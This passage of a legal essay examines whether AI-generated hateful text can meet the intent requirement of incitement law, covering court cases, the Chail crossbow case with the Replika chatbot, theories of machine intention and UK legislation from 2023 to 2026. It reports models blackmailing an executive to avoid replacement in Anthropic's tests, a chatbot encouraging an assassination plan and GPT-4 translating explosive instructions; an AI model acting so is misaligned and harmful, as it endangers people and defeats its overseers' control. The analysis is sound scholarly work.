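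Kay received 38 months, seven more than Connolly, whose words he had echoed. Most of the gap comes from how he pleaded, not from English law punishing copying more severely than composing. The judge started from four years and took off a fifth, because Kay had admitted most of the facts but lost the argument about intent. With the usual reduction of a third for an early guilty plea, he would have received 32 months, almost the same as Connolly.

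A publisher can also be guilty in England without a finding of intent. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Gateshead Man Sentenced for Inciting Racial Hatred* reports that Lee Cole, whose posts included a video made by other people, admitted six offences of inciting racial hatred "through recklessness" (the police's wording, not the Act's). In March 2025 a court gave him 12 months in prison, suspended for two years. Recklessness would not have been enough for a criminal conviction under the Rabat test. Someone who generates abuse with a model for fun and posts it without caring who reads it could be in the same position as Cole.

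German prosecutors also treat passing on material as spreading it. In April 2025 a Bavarian court issued a penal order (a written conviction that the accused can contest) against a 64-year-old man who had retweeted or forwarded other people's posts. Amtsgericht Haßfurt's *Amtsgericht Haßberge erlässt Strafbefehl* (2025) lists five counts of spreading Nazi symbols and one of publicly trivialising a Nazi crime. He was eventually fined €825, according to Brussels Signal's *German who 'insulted' ex-minister fined for social media posts* (2025), but the conviction was for the symbols and not for incitement.

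A Berlin case from January 2026 is more useful on intent. A man had equated Gaza with Auschwitz in an Instagram comment, and told the court he never meant to trivialise the Holocaust. The prosecutor agreed that this was not his aim but argued that he had knowingly accepted it, according to Volksstimme's *Volksverhetzung auf Instagram*. The court convicted him and fined him €6,000, though he could still appeal. A user who skims a model's output, sees that it may be hateful and posts it anyway has accepted the result in much the same way. But trivialising Nazi crimes is a separate offence within section 130, so the case does not settle what state of mind "inciting" requires.

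### Convictions involving AI-made material

The clearest conviction for posting AI-made hateful material comes from Austria. In February 2026 a court in Wiener Neustadt tried a 57-year-old businessman with more than 8,000 Facebook followers for *Verhetzung*, the offence of incitement to hatred. Kurier's *Hass im Netz mit KI-Bildern* reports that he had shared an AI-generated picture, captioned "Höllensommer" ("summer from hell"), of a frightened, light-skinned girl in the water with seven dark-skinned men crowding around her. He had also shared a video about an invented revenge killing of a Syrian rapist.

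He admitted both posts but said he had added nothing and "only shared" them. The judge still convicted him over the picture and gave him a suspended sentence of ten months. She found that the picture was plainly artificial and, without doubt, meant to stir up hatred against a particular group. She acquitted him over the video because she could not disprove his claim that he had believed the story.

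The use of AI therefore seems to have counted against him. Someone who forwards what he takes to be news can say that he wanted to inform people, but that excuse is much weaker for an obviously invented scene. But the reasoning, at least as a newspaper reported it, has a gap. The judge described what the picture was meant to do, while a conviction required proof of what the man himself intended. If a human artist drew a caricature, a court can ask what the artist wanted and whether the sharer wanted it too. A generated picture may only look purposeful, so a court has to infer the sharer's aim from other evidence, such as his caption, earlier posts or answers in court. This defendant already had a conviction for a post with Nazi content, and he said, implausibly, that he paid no attention to skin colour.

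There seems to be no well-known British or German conviction for stirring up hatred that rests on AI-generated material. The closest case is that of Wayne O'Rourke, who was sentenced to three years in prison in August 2024 for stirring up racial hatred. He had posted AI-generated images linking Muslim men to bestiality, according to *Three year prison sentence for X user who incited racism online* by Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim incidents in Britain. The report does not indicate that the images were part of the charge. The court heard about posts he made after the Southport murders, urging people onto the streets and cheering on rioters. The judge rejected his claim of "dark humour" and told him he had been instigating the disorder.

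There was AI-generated material to prosecute, despite the lack of convictions. Less than three hours after the Southport murders, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated image of knife-wielding men in Muslim dress beside a crying child, and the post drew about 900,000 views, according to CREST. Other people used Suno, a music generator, to make songs about the murders, including one with a line about hunting people down. The Oversight Board later judged similar images under Meta's rules. Prosecutors may have had easier cases to bring, since a post in which someone writes under his own name that hotels should burn provides most of the evidence.

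### Why asking is different from publishing

The novelist in case B has only requested the leaflet. For the offences of stirring up hatred, the Public Order Act defines publication as publication "to the public or a section of the public". A reply in a private chat reaches neither, because its only reader is the person who asked for it. The Rabat definition of advocacy has a similar limit.

Possessing a text can still be a crime under section 29G of the Act, which makes it an offence to possess threatening material with a view to publishing it, if the person intends it to stir up religious hatred. The man in case A might therefore be guilty before he posts anything. The novelist would not be guilty, even if she plans to publish her book, because she doesn't intend it to stir up hatred.

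Lawmakers can punish people for making material when they think making it is itself the harm. Since February 2026 it has been illegal in Britain to create intimate AI images of real people without their consent, whether or not anyone shares them. UKNIP's *Strood Man First in Kent Convicted for Creating AI Deepfake Sex Images* (2026) reports that a man pleaded guilty to this in June. Such an image wrongs the woman it shows even if only its maker sees it. A leaflet against a minority does most of its harm by influencing readers, so the case for punishing someone for merely creating it is much weaker. An offence of generating hateful text would also cover the novelist, and probably the engineers who test whether a model will refuse to write it.

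It is less clear whether the operator's communication is private. A ghostwriter who emails a leaflet to one client has not addressed the public, but a man who hands out leaflets on a street corner has, even though he gives them to one person at a time. If the bot in case D offers its leaflet privately to ten thousand users, its operator looks more like the man on the corner. A court could reasonably call those users a section of the public, though each saw only a private conversation.

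### A listener with no human encourager

An answer can do harm even when it reaches only one person. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

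The sentencing remarks, Hilliard's *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail* (2023), quote some of Chail's exchanges with the chatbot. On 5 December he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Five days later he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

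The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, but one on each side thought the chatbot might have made matters worse. A psychiatrist treating him thought his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. The other, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

Saying that the chatbot caused the attack would overstate its role. Chail had formed the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. The chatbot also told him on 11 December that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he had remembered this inside the castle grounds and given himself up, and Hilliard accepted that explanation.

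Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. He was sentenced to nine years in custody, starting in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and a further five on licence. Nobody else was prosecuted. If a friend had sent him the same replies, prosecutors could have considered a charge of encouraging a crime, which does not require a public audience. They would have had to show that the friend meant to encourage the killing, or believed both that the messages would encourage it and that Chail would go through with it. But no person wrote the replies, and presumably nobody at Replika knew of the plan.

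The gap here differs from the one in case B, where the novelist's leaflet has no audience. Chail was a very attentive audience, but no human encouraged him. Even if the law counted a single listener as an audience, there would have been nobody to charge with incitement. Nor was this incitement to hatred in the Rabat sense, because the target was one woman, not a group, although Chail said he wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar.

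According to Allen, Chail's was still the only confirmed case by December 2025 in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise himself towards political violence, although several other attackers had used AI to plan attacks or make explosives. Hall, the terrorism reviewer, describes chatbots as "capable of harm but lacking in legal responsibility", and has raised the idea of a new offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred. That offence might cover the operator in case D. It would not have covered anyone in Chail's case, because Replika's makers had designed a companion, and its readiness to agree with its user was part of the product.

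## Can a language model itself intend to incite?

Nobody wrote the replies that encouraged Chail, and apparently nobody at xAI read Grok's posts about Hitler before they appeared. If chatbots could intend to incite, they could count as the speakers in such cases. The Rabat test involves two intentions, to promote hatred and to move an audience to act on it. Whether a model can have either depends largely on what "intention" means, and philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers use the word differently.

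### The case that models intend nothing

The philosopher Paul Grice explained meaning by the effect a speaker intends to have on a listener. When a woman tells her neighbour that his gate is open, she intends him to believe it, and to believe it partly because he recognises that she wants him to. Philosophers call this a communicative intention. An inciter seems to need a similar intention, because he wants an audience to take up his hatred and act on it.

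*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models lack the intentions that words need in order to refer to things. On this account, models learn only from text, so they have no information about the things that words refer to and cannot intend to refer to them. If a word's meaning on a given occasion depends on what the speaker intended, a model's output has no meaning. This is hard to accept for the leaflet in the five cases, because its readers would understand who was supposed to leave town.

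*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also denies that chatbots have communicative intentions, but holds that their output is still meaningful. Training rewards a chatbot for text that suits the dialogue, which is not simply text that the audience will understand or believe. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that the meaning is a kind of make-believe. Under either view, a court could call a text hateful and dangerous without finding that anyone meant it.

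The argument from training depends on what a company rewards. If a company scored a model on how many angry replies its posts attracted, training would favour text for its effect on readers, and it would be misleading to describe the model as merely continuing a dialogue.

*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025), an article on the free speech clause of the US First Amendment, argues more broadly that models cannot intend anything. It holds that intention requires sentience and self-awareness, and that models have neither. On this view, a model has no desires or beliefs and no idea what its reader may be thinking. It would therefore fail both parts of the Rabat requirement, since it could not want people either to hate a minority or to attack it.

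Atkinson and colleagues support this with a list of differences between models and human minds, some of which are out of date, such as the claim that models cannot make significant innovations. The requirement of sentience doesn't depend on that list, but it is a philosophical assumption. Courts have never needed to examine it, because every defendant so far has been a person or an organisation run by people. Someone who thinks of intention as a pattern of planning and choice could reject that assumption.

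Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, also concludes that the output is not protected speech, but he does not deny that a model could mean something. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that the output expresses neither the company's message, since the company wants a system that can express almost anything, nor the user's, since the user wants something new. He allows that some outputs might communicate the AI's own message, but argues that they would still be unprotected because an AI has no constitutional rights. His conclusion could therefore hold even if models were found to have intentions, whereas Atkinson and colleagues would have to rely on their separate point that the First Amendment protects only humans.

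### Intention as a reason for acting

Computer scientists have tried to define intention without settling whether a machine has feelings. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) wants definitions that depend as little as possible on how an AI system works. Under his requirements, a system can intend a result that is unlikely or that it fails to achieve. This suits incitement, which can be a crime even if nobody acts on it.

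*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention mathematically. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if, had another action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the action it took. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

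In simplified form, let *a* be the action that the agent takes, *b* an alternative and *O* an outcome of *a*. Let EU be expected utility, meaning how well the agent expects to do by its own measure of success. The agent intends *O* if there is some *b* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it),

and if this stops being true when *O* is no longer fixed. The full definition also covers an agent with several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. It then fixes the smallest set of outcomes that makes the alternative as good.

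The agent in case E had the job of getting people to a council meeting. Suppose it scores a full hall at 10 points and subtracts 1 point for posting the hateful leaflet, because the network might suspend the account. A plain notice carries no such risk but leaves the hall empty, so it scores 0. The leaflet scores 9, so the agent posts it. The leaflet also makes readers hate the minority, and the table shows that whether the agent intends this depends on why people come to the meeting.

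| Why people come | Leaflet | Notice | Notice, full hall guaranteed | Notice, hatred guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet makes them hate the minority | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The scandal over the leaflet publicises the meeting | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The agent intends the full hall in both rows, because if a full hall were guaranteed, the notice would be a better choice than the leaflet. In the first row it also intends the hatred, as a means of filling the hall. In the second row the hatred is a side effect, because guaranteeing it would not make the notice a better choice. If a reader later smashes a shopkeeper's window, the agent does not intend that in either row, because it gets no reward for broken windows. It could therefore intend to promote hatred without intending to move people to violence, like the blogger who would be horrified if a reader threw a stone.

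This definition covers only purpose. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds side effects that the actor knows will follow. Under that wider definition, the agent in the second row intends the hatred if it foresees clearly enough that hatred will result, though the Rabat Plan leaves open whether such knowledge would count as intent.

### Testing for intention

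A real model has no readable list of points, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their first definition if the system always takes the best available action and changes course only when it would gain by doing so.

An example from the video game CoinRun shows why reliably producing a result is weak evidence of intending it. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right. It had collected coins reliably without intending to. Similarly, a bot whose posts reliably stir up hatred may be pursuing something else, such as replies.

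Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana" once. When the user asked for breakfast ideas, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation to monkeys. By this definition, GPT-4 intended an effect on its audience, though a trivial one that the researchers had chosen.

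In another of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. But perhaps it had not connected the instructions with C-4 until he named the explosive, or perhaps the name made it put safety before helpfulness. A test for incitement would face the same problem. A model told that a town's residents already hate the minority might stop writing the leaflet because the request now looks more dangerous, not because it had achieved its aim.

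In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported tests of 16 models in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model managing a firm's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to pursue their goals, so these figures do not predict how often models blackmail people in ordinary use.

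Blackmail works only by changing what the reader decides to do, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that a model can select words for their effect on a person, which is part of what an inciter does. But the message went to one man and had nothing to do with hatred of a group. The results make it harder to argue that no model could have the second Rabat intention in a functional sense, but they do not show that Grok, for example, had either intention in July 2025.

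Critics can reply that the functional definition is too broad. A thermostat would pass the behavioural test because it turns off the heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test may cover a very wide range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet the test's assumptions. A broad definition may suit engineers who want to predict what a system will do next, but criminal lawyers use intention to decide who deserves punishment, and nobody thinks a thermostat can deserve it.

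### Can a machine urge people to do something?

Inciting is what philosophers call a speech act, something people do by speaking, such as promising or apologising. Most of the debate about machines concerns a different speech act, assertion, which means putting something forward as true.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system must meet two requirements to assert anything. Its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may change that, but those agents still can't sanction the model.

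Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think there are weighty considerations both for and against the view that chatbots can make assertions. They place chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertors". This may describe chatbots well, but a criminal court has to convict or acquit, so it cannot use a similar intermediate category for incitement.

The two requirements can be adapted to urging. The output would need to have the function of getting people to act. The leaflets in case D plausibly have that function because the operator set up the bot to stir people up, while the reply in case C probably lacks it because the bot's job was to answer questions. The sanction requirement is harder to meet. A company can retrain a model or switch it off, but this may not count as a sanction, since a mechanic also adjusts a faulty brake without holding it to any rule. An anonymous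 pamphleteer may escape sanctions too, but people could sanction him if they found him.

Other speech acts raise similar doubts. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz note in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots routinely produce text in the form of an apology, but see reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologise. Urging, unlike apologising, does not involve taking responsibility, but a person who urges neighbours to drive out a minority can still be asked to justify it and held to the reasons they give.

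Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertions, which an AI system produces on behalf of a person. This fits the man in case A, who used a model to deliver his own message. It fits case C badly, because the bot's owner had no such message to deliver. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* criticises shifting responsibility for a chatbot's speech to its owner, arguing that the commitments people make in speaking attach to the speaker. An owner may well have to pay for the damage without having urged anyone to do anything.

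### Why a positive answer would not produce a defendant

Even if a court accepted the functional definition and found that a model had both Rabat intentions, it could not convict the model, because criminal offences apply to persons. Section 18 of Britain's Public Order Act begins with "A person who", and the law treats companies, but not models, as persons. If it did treat models as persons, it would be hard to identify the defendant, since thousands of copies may be running at once and the copy that wrote the leaflet may have stopped a second later.

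Legislators could create a new kind of legal person, as they did for companies. But a company has money to pay a fine and people who can change how it behaves, whereas a model, as Atkinson and colleagues point out, cannot own property. Deleting the model would prevent further leaflets, as destroying printed copies would, but punishment also expresses blame. Blame makes sense only for someone who could have understood that the act was wrong and refrained, and an intention in the functional sense does not establish that capacity. The law does not prosecute small children, for example, although they form intentions.

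Finding intent in a model might even help a guilty person. If someone sends a young child to steal, English law treats the sender as the thief, because the child is an innocent agent. The operator in case D looks much like the sender. If courts began to say his bot had a will of its own, his lawyers would try to shift the blame onto it. These difficulties are one reason some lawyers would rather judge AI systems by objective standards of conduct.

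### Does output without a speaker lose its protection?

If a language model cannot intend anything, it cannot incite. But if words must also be intended to count as speech, even a model's harmless output may not be protected from censorship.

Atkinson and colleagues largely accept this consequence. They argue that virtually no model output is speech, so users have no free speech right to receive it. They compare it to paint that someone knocks over onto a sheet of paper. A police officer may throw that paper away without interfering with anybody's expression, whereas a portrait is different because a painter meant something by it. They consider what users then do with model output protected, because at that point a person is communicating. They would still require the government to give more than a token justification when a restriction is likely to affect what people later say.

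Salib gives more weight to listeners' interests. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the US government had refused a visa to Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter the country. The Supreme Court recognised that his American audience had an interest in hearing him, but it upheld the refusal. Salib thinks a chatbot is in roughly the same position, with no First Amendment rights of its own but with users who have an interest in what it produces.

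Salib would deny full protection to a model's output, which avoids a problem in American incitement law. If the output had full protection but the model had no aims, the output could never be "directed to" lawless action, as the Brandenburg test requires, and the state might be unable to restrict even a call for a riot that evening. Salib is less certain about bigoted output than about instructions for weapons, because a rule against bigotry singles out a viewpoint. He doubts that *Kleindienst* clearly permits that outside immigration and national security.

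European lawyers took up the question later, starting from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to impart them. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) uses the right to receive information to argue that AI output can count as speech even if it has no speaker. He cites the legal scholar Katja de Vries, who reads the Convention's word "everyone" as excluding AI systems and therefore relies on the reader's right instead.

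The European Court of Human Rights has protected readers in this way before. In *Cengiz v. Turkey* (2015), Turkish authorities blocked all of YouTube because of ten pages. Law professors who used the site complained, and the Court found a violation even though the order was not aimed at them. That case concerned videos that people uploaded, so it supports the argument only by analogy. Bassini expects that the Court could review a limit on AI output under the same article.

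He also distinguishes coverage from protection. Speech is covered if the state has to justify restricting it, and protected if the justification fails. A state could therefore forbid models to produce illegal content if the ban passed the Article 10 test. The same reasoning works for the ICCPR, because Article 19(2) includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. The ICCPR's test for restrictions does not require intent, so a machine's lack of aims would not prevent a state from restricting its output, whereas under Brandenburg it might.

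The reader-based view is more convincing than the comparison with spilled paint. A government that ordered every chatbot to stop criticising its ministers would be censoring what citizens can read, even if no chatbot has ever meant anything it wrote. It is consistent to require intent for a conviction but not for coverage by free speech law. The first rule protects people from punishment for what they did not mean, and the second protects readers, who can learn from a text whatever its origin. How much readers lose when a text is withheld depends on the text and the occasion. Someone who asked when the market opens loses nothing if the state keeps the leaflet out of the answer, but a historian who asks a model to explain wartime propaganda with examples might lose a lot.

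## Can the intent of the company or operator fill the gap?

No court can convict a language model, but a court or regulator can look for a person behind the output and ask what that person intended. The British Parliament made this a rule in the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal posts, including posts by bots. The rule makes sense for a bot that posts messages somebody typed in beforehand, but it is much harder to apply to a bot that composes its own messages.

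### The person assumed to control the bot

Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), content is illegal if using, possessing or publishing it amounts to any of a long list of criminal offences, including stirring up hatred. The Act has no separate definition of hateful content. Section 59(12) provides that a bot's content is "capable of amounting to an offence" even though the bot cannot commit one, so a platform cannot argue that nothing a bot writes is illegal.

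That provision deals with conduct and leaves the state of mind open, according to Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's guide. Under section 192, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that all the elements of an offence are present, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. This standard is far lower than a criminal court's, and the platform judges only on the information reasonably available to it.

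Under section 192(7) of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a platform assessing a bot's post considers the state of mind of "a person who may be assumed to control the bot or tool", or of the person who actually controls it if the platform knows who that is.

Under attributed intent, the law treats a person's state of mind as the state of mind behind a machine's output, even if nobody finds or charges that person. Suppose a man writes thirty messages calling for attacks on mosques and sets a program to post one every hour. A moderator does not know his name, but can safely infer that whoever runs the account wants to stir up hatred, because somebody must have chosen those messages. If the inference is wrong, the account's owner loses some posts but does not go to prison, which is a fair reason to accept a lower standard of proof.

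### When nobody chose the words

With a language model, a person can control the bot without choosing what it writes. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, notes that the Act does not specify what control of a bot means. He adds that Ofcom, which enforces the Act, treated bots in its draft guidance as simple tools that post pre-programmed content. In case C, the user, the operator and the provider each had some control, but none of them controlled the sentences.

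Deciding who controls the bot also establishes only whose intent to examine, not what that person intended. The operator in case D told his bot to produce such leaflets, so a platform that saw several of them could correctly infer what he wanted. The campaign manager in case E controls her agent in any ordinary sense, since she gave it a goal and a password, but she wanted a full council meeting. A moderator who saw only the leaflet under her name would probably infer, wrongly, that she meant to stir up hatred.

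The Act would still require the platform to remove the leaflet, because the test is what the platform can reasonably infer from what it knows. If she then explained that an AI agent had posted it while she was on holiday, and the platform believed her, the platform would no longer have grounds for that inference, but the leaflet would be as dangerous as before. It is odd that a platform's duty to remove a text can end when the platform learns more about who wrote it, though in practice few platforms would put the text back.

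Winston Taylor thinks ascribing intent might be more convincing when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when it runs on less predictable AI. If the offence requires intent and a platform cannot infer it, the text is not illegal content and the platform has no duty to act on it. The platform can still delete the text under its own terms of service.

How often this happens depends on the offence. The English offence of stirring up racial hatred does not always require intent, so a platform judging a bot's tirade against Jews or Sikhs may only have to consider whether the person in control could plausibly claim not to have known about the text. That claim is reasonable on the first day but weak after a week of complaints. The offence of stirring up religious hatred always requires intent, so a similar tirade against Muslims might not be illegal content, however many people read it.

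On social networks, these duties also apply only to user-generated content. Winston Taylor says this includes the output of an automated tool that a user applies, seemingly even one hired from another company. In Ofcom's view, it also includes the output of chatbots that users create and make available to others, so the Act probably covers the Islamic State commander chatbot on Character.ai. But a chatbot that the network itself runs is not a user, and its posts may fall outside the duties whatever anyone intended. A companion app such as Replika, where users do not encounter one another's content, is probably not a regulated service of this kind.

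### Prosecuting the person who built it

Terrorism law has a similar gap, which Hall discusses in an annex on generative AI. He writes that chatbots cannot commit offences, and that nobody can conspire with one or encourage one to commit a crime. Any defendant has to be a person involved in developing, providing or using the chatbot.

The user is the person most directly connected to the text. If a user's prompt led a public chatbot to post terrorist propaganda, the user might count as its publisher, but prosecutors would have to prove that the user could predict what the chatbot would write. In a private conversation, no other person receives the text, so the offences of encouraging terrorism and spreading terrorist propaganda do not apply. Hall calls this a "closed loop", and Chail's conversations with Sarai were an example.

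Developers are even harder to hold liable. A person who trains a model does not seem to be the publisher of the text it later generates. The Serious Crime Act 2007 punishes people who encourage or assist someone else's offence, but it mainly applies to a person who supplies the model directly to the user. In a closed loop, there may also be no offence to assist.

Hall also doubts that a developer is guilty merely for failing to stop misuse. An English arson case about a dropped cigarette established that someone who creates a danger has a duty to counteract it. Hall knows of no precedent for applying that duty to a person who made it easier for others to produce speech.

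Treating knowledge as intent could fill the gap, but Hall explains that it would extend intent too far. English criminal law already allows knowledge to count as intent when a result is virtually certain, and the Rabat Plan does not clearly rule this out. A company whose model has millions of users may be virtually certain that some of them will generate terrorist content. On this approach, the company would intend that content, and so would the developer of a word processor. More specific knowledge is a better basis for blame. An operator who knows that his bot produces a hateful leaflet every morning, and leaves it running, is more blameworthy than a company that knows only that someone will misuse its product.

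Hall proposes an offence of making or supplying a program designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. It is modelled on section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, under which a person who makes or supplies a program intending it for use in hacking is guilty even if nobody ever uses it. Hall prefers this to a terrorism offence because it would be immensely difficult to prove that somebody designed a chatbot to produce the narrow range of text that terrorism law covers. A hatred offence would also avoid labelling programmers as terrorists.

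This idea is attractive because the unpredictability of the output would no longer matter. Prosecutors would have to prove what the program was for, and could use its instructions, training data and advertising as evidence. The operator in case D could be guilty before his bot had produced any text. The offence would need careful drafting, with an exception for satirists and researchers. Hall himself needed such an exception for his Osama bin Laden chatbot. In the speech *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism* (2024), he recalled that the chatbot had been very easy to make, and suspected that no amount of regulation higher up the chain could have stopped him.

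Hall acknowledges several objections. He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and he expects propagandists to use ordinary models, so the offence might apply to very few people. The risk of prosecution could scare developers away from Britain. The link between most harmful text and any violence is also remote. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017, was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, and the BBC was rightly not liable for the attack.

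The offence would not apply to cases C and E, since nobody designed those systems to spread hatred. This is probably the right result for a crime that carries a prison sentence.

### What Parliament changed in 2026

Parliament has since created offences of this type for sexual images, but not for hatred. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, criminalises AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, according to a government factsheet (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) lists new offences aimed at generators of intimate images as well.

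For other illegal output, section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit priority offences, the crimes to which that Act gives most weight. This power is not limited to user-generated content, so regulations could impose duties on the company behind a chatbot even if its users never see one another's conversations.

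Section 216A does not supply the missing intent. "Illegal AI-generated content" still means content that amounts to an offence, so if the offence requires intent, somebody must have had it. Ministers could change this, because the power covers any provision that mentions a bot, and section 216A gives section 59(12) as an example. They might, for instance, replace the search for a controller with a test of the text's likely effect.

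Such a change would deserve a proper debate but might not get one. In *Round 2*, a note of March 2026, Hall objected that each House of Parliament would approve the regulations in a single vote and could not amend them. He also warned that the power was wide enough to create new criminal offences and asked for an exclusion, but the enacted section does not contain one.

Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they publish draft regulations first. In early December, neither the report nor the draft regulations seemed to have appeared. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), published on 10 November, reports that the government's plans for chatbots mostly concern children. The government had announced regular breaks for users under 18 and was considering a ban on chatbots that pose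 a serious threat to them.

The 2026 Act did not make it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces dangerous text, though lawyers have disagreed about this. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that it did, as does another law firm, Wiggin. The error is understandable, because the House of Lords had voted for such an offence in March. The House of Commons Library (2026) lists that change among the amendments that did not come from the government.

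Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, put forward the proposal in a group of amendments. Its opening words, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), covered anyone who created or supplied a chatbot that "produces language promoting" terrorist offences or real-world violence. They did not mention intent. A second part covered people who supplied a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). RPC, also a law firm, still treated the proposal as pending in June, six weeks after the Act became law without it.

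The government opposed the offence in the House of Commons on 14 April. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Sarah Jones, argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law and would apply to companies abroad. She also wanted to remove any ambiguity over whether the Online Safety Act applied to services like Grok.

Two days later Kidron told the Lords that the promised regulations would not cover enforcement or redress and would leave parents with nowhere to go (Parallel Parliament). Peers then voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on the offence (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The government had instead offered a duty to report on progress, which became section 249.

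Section 250 of the Act has attracted less attention but could matter more when a company intends harm. Since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. If a senior manager committed an offence by ordering staff to make a public chatbot stir up hatred, the company would be guilty too. But the rule applies only if at least one senior manager is guilty, so it can't be used to combine several engineers' vague worries into an intention that none of them had.

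### An aim to incite, or only the effect

Texas chose a civil rule based on intent. Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The state attorney general can seek financial penalties, but must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a prohibited way.

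The Texas rule would probably apply to the operator in case D, because his leaflets urge readers to drive people out of their homes. It would not prohibit a bot that only taught readers to despise a minority, because hatred is not on its list. In cases C and E, nobody aimed to incite anything, so the attorney general would have no claim.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's introductory recitals, neither the company that supplies the system nor the one that uses it needs to have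 intended the harm.

The word "effect" suggests that the ban could apply in case C, but it would still fit most hateful text poorly. A leaflet that openly tells people to drive out their neighbours is not especially deceptive, and a reader who acts on it may know exactly what he is doing. The word "purposefully" also reintroduces a purpose requirement, although the European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed. Article 5 would more naturally cover a companion chatbot that slowly talked a lonely user into hating a minority than a leaflet.

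### Judging conduct instead of states of mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should apply objective standards to AI programs and to the people who design and use them, rather than depend on a machine's intentions. One such standard presumes that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another requires people to take reasonable care when they build or deploy a program.

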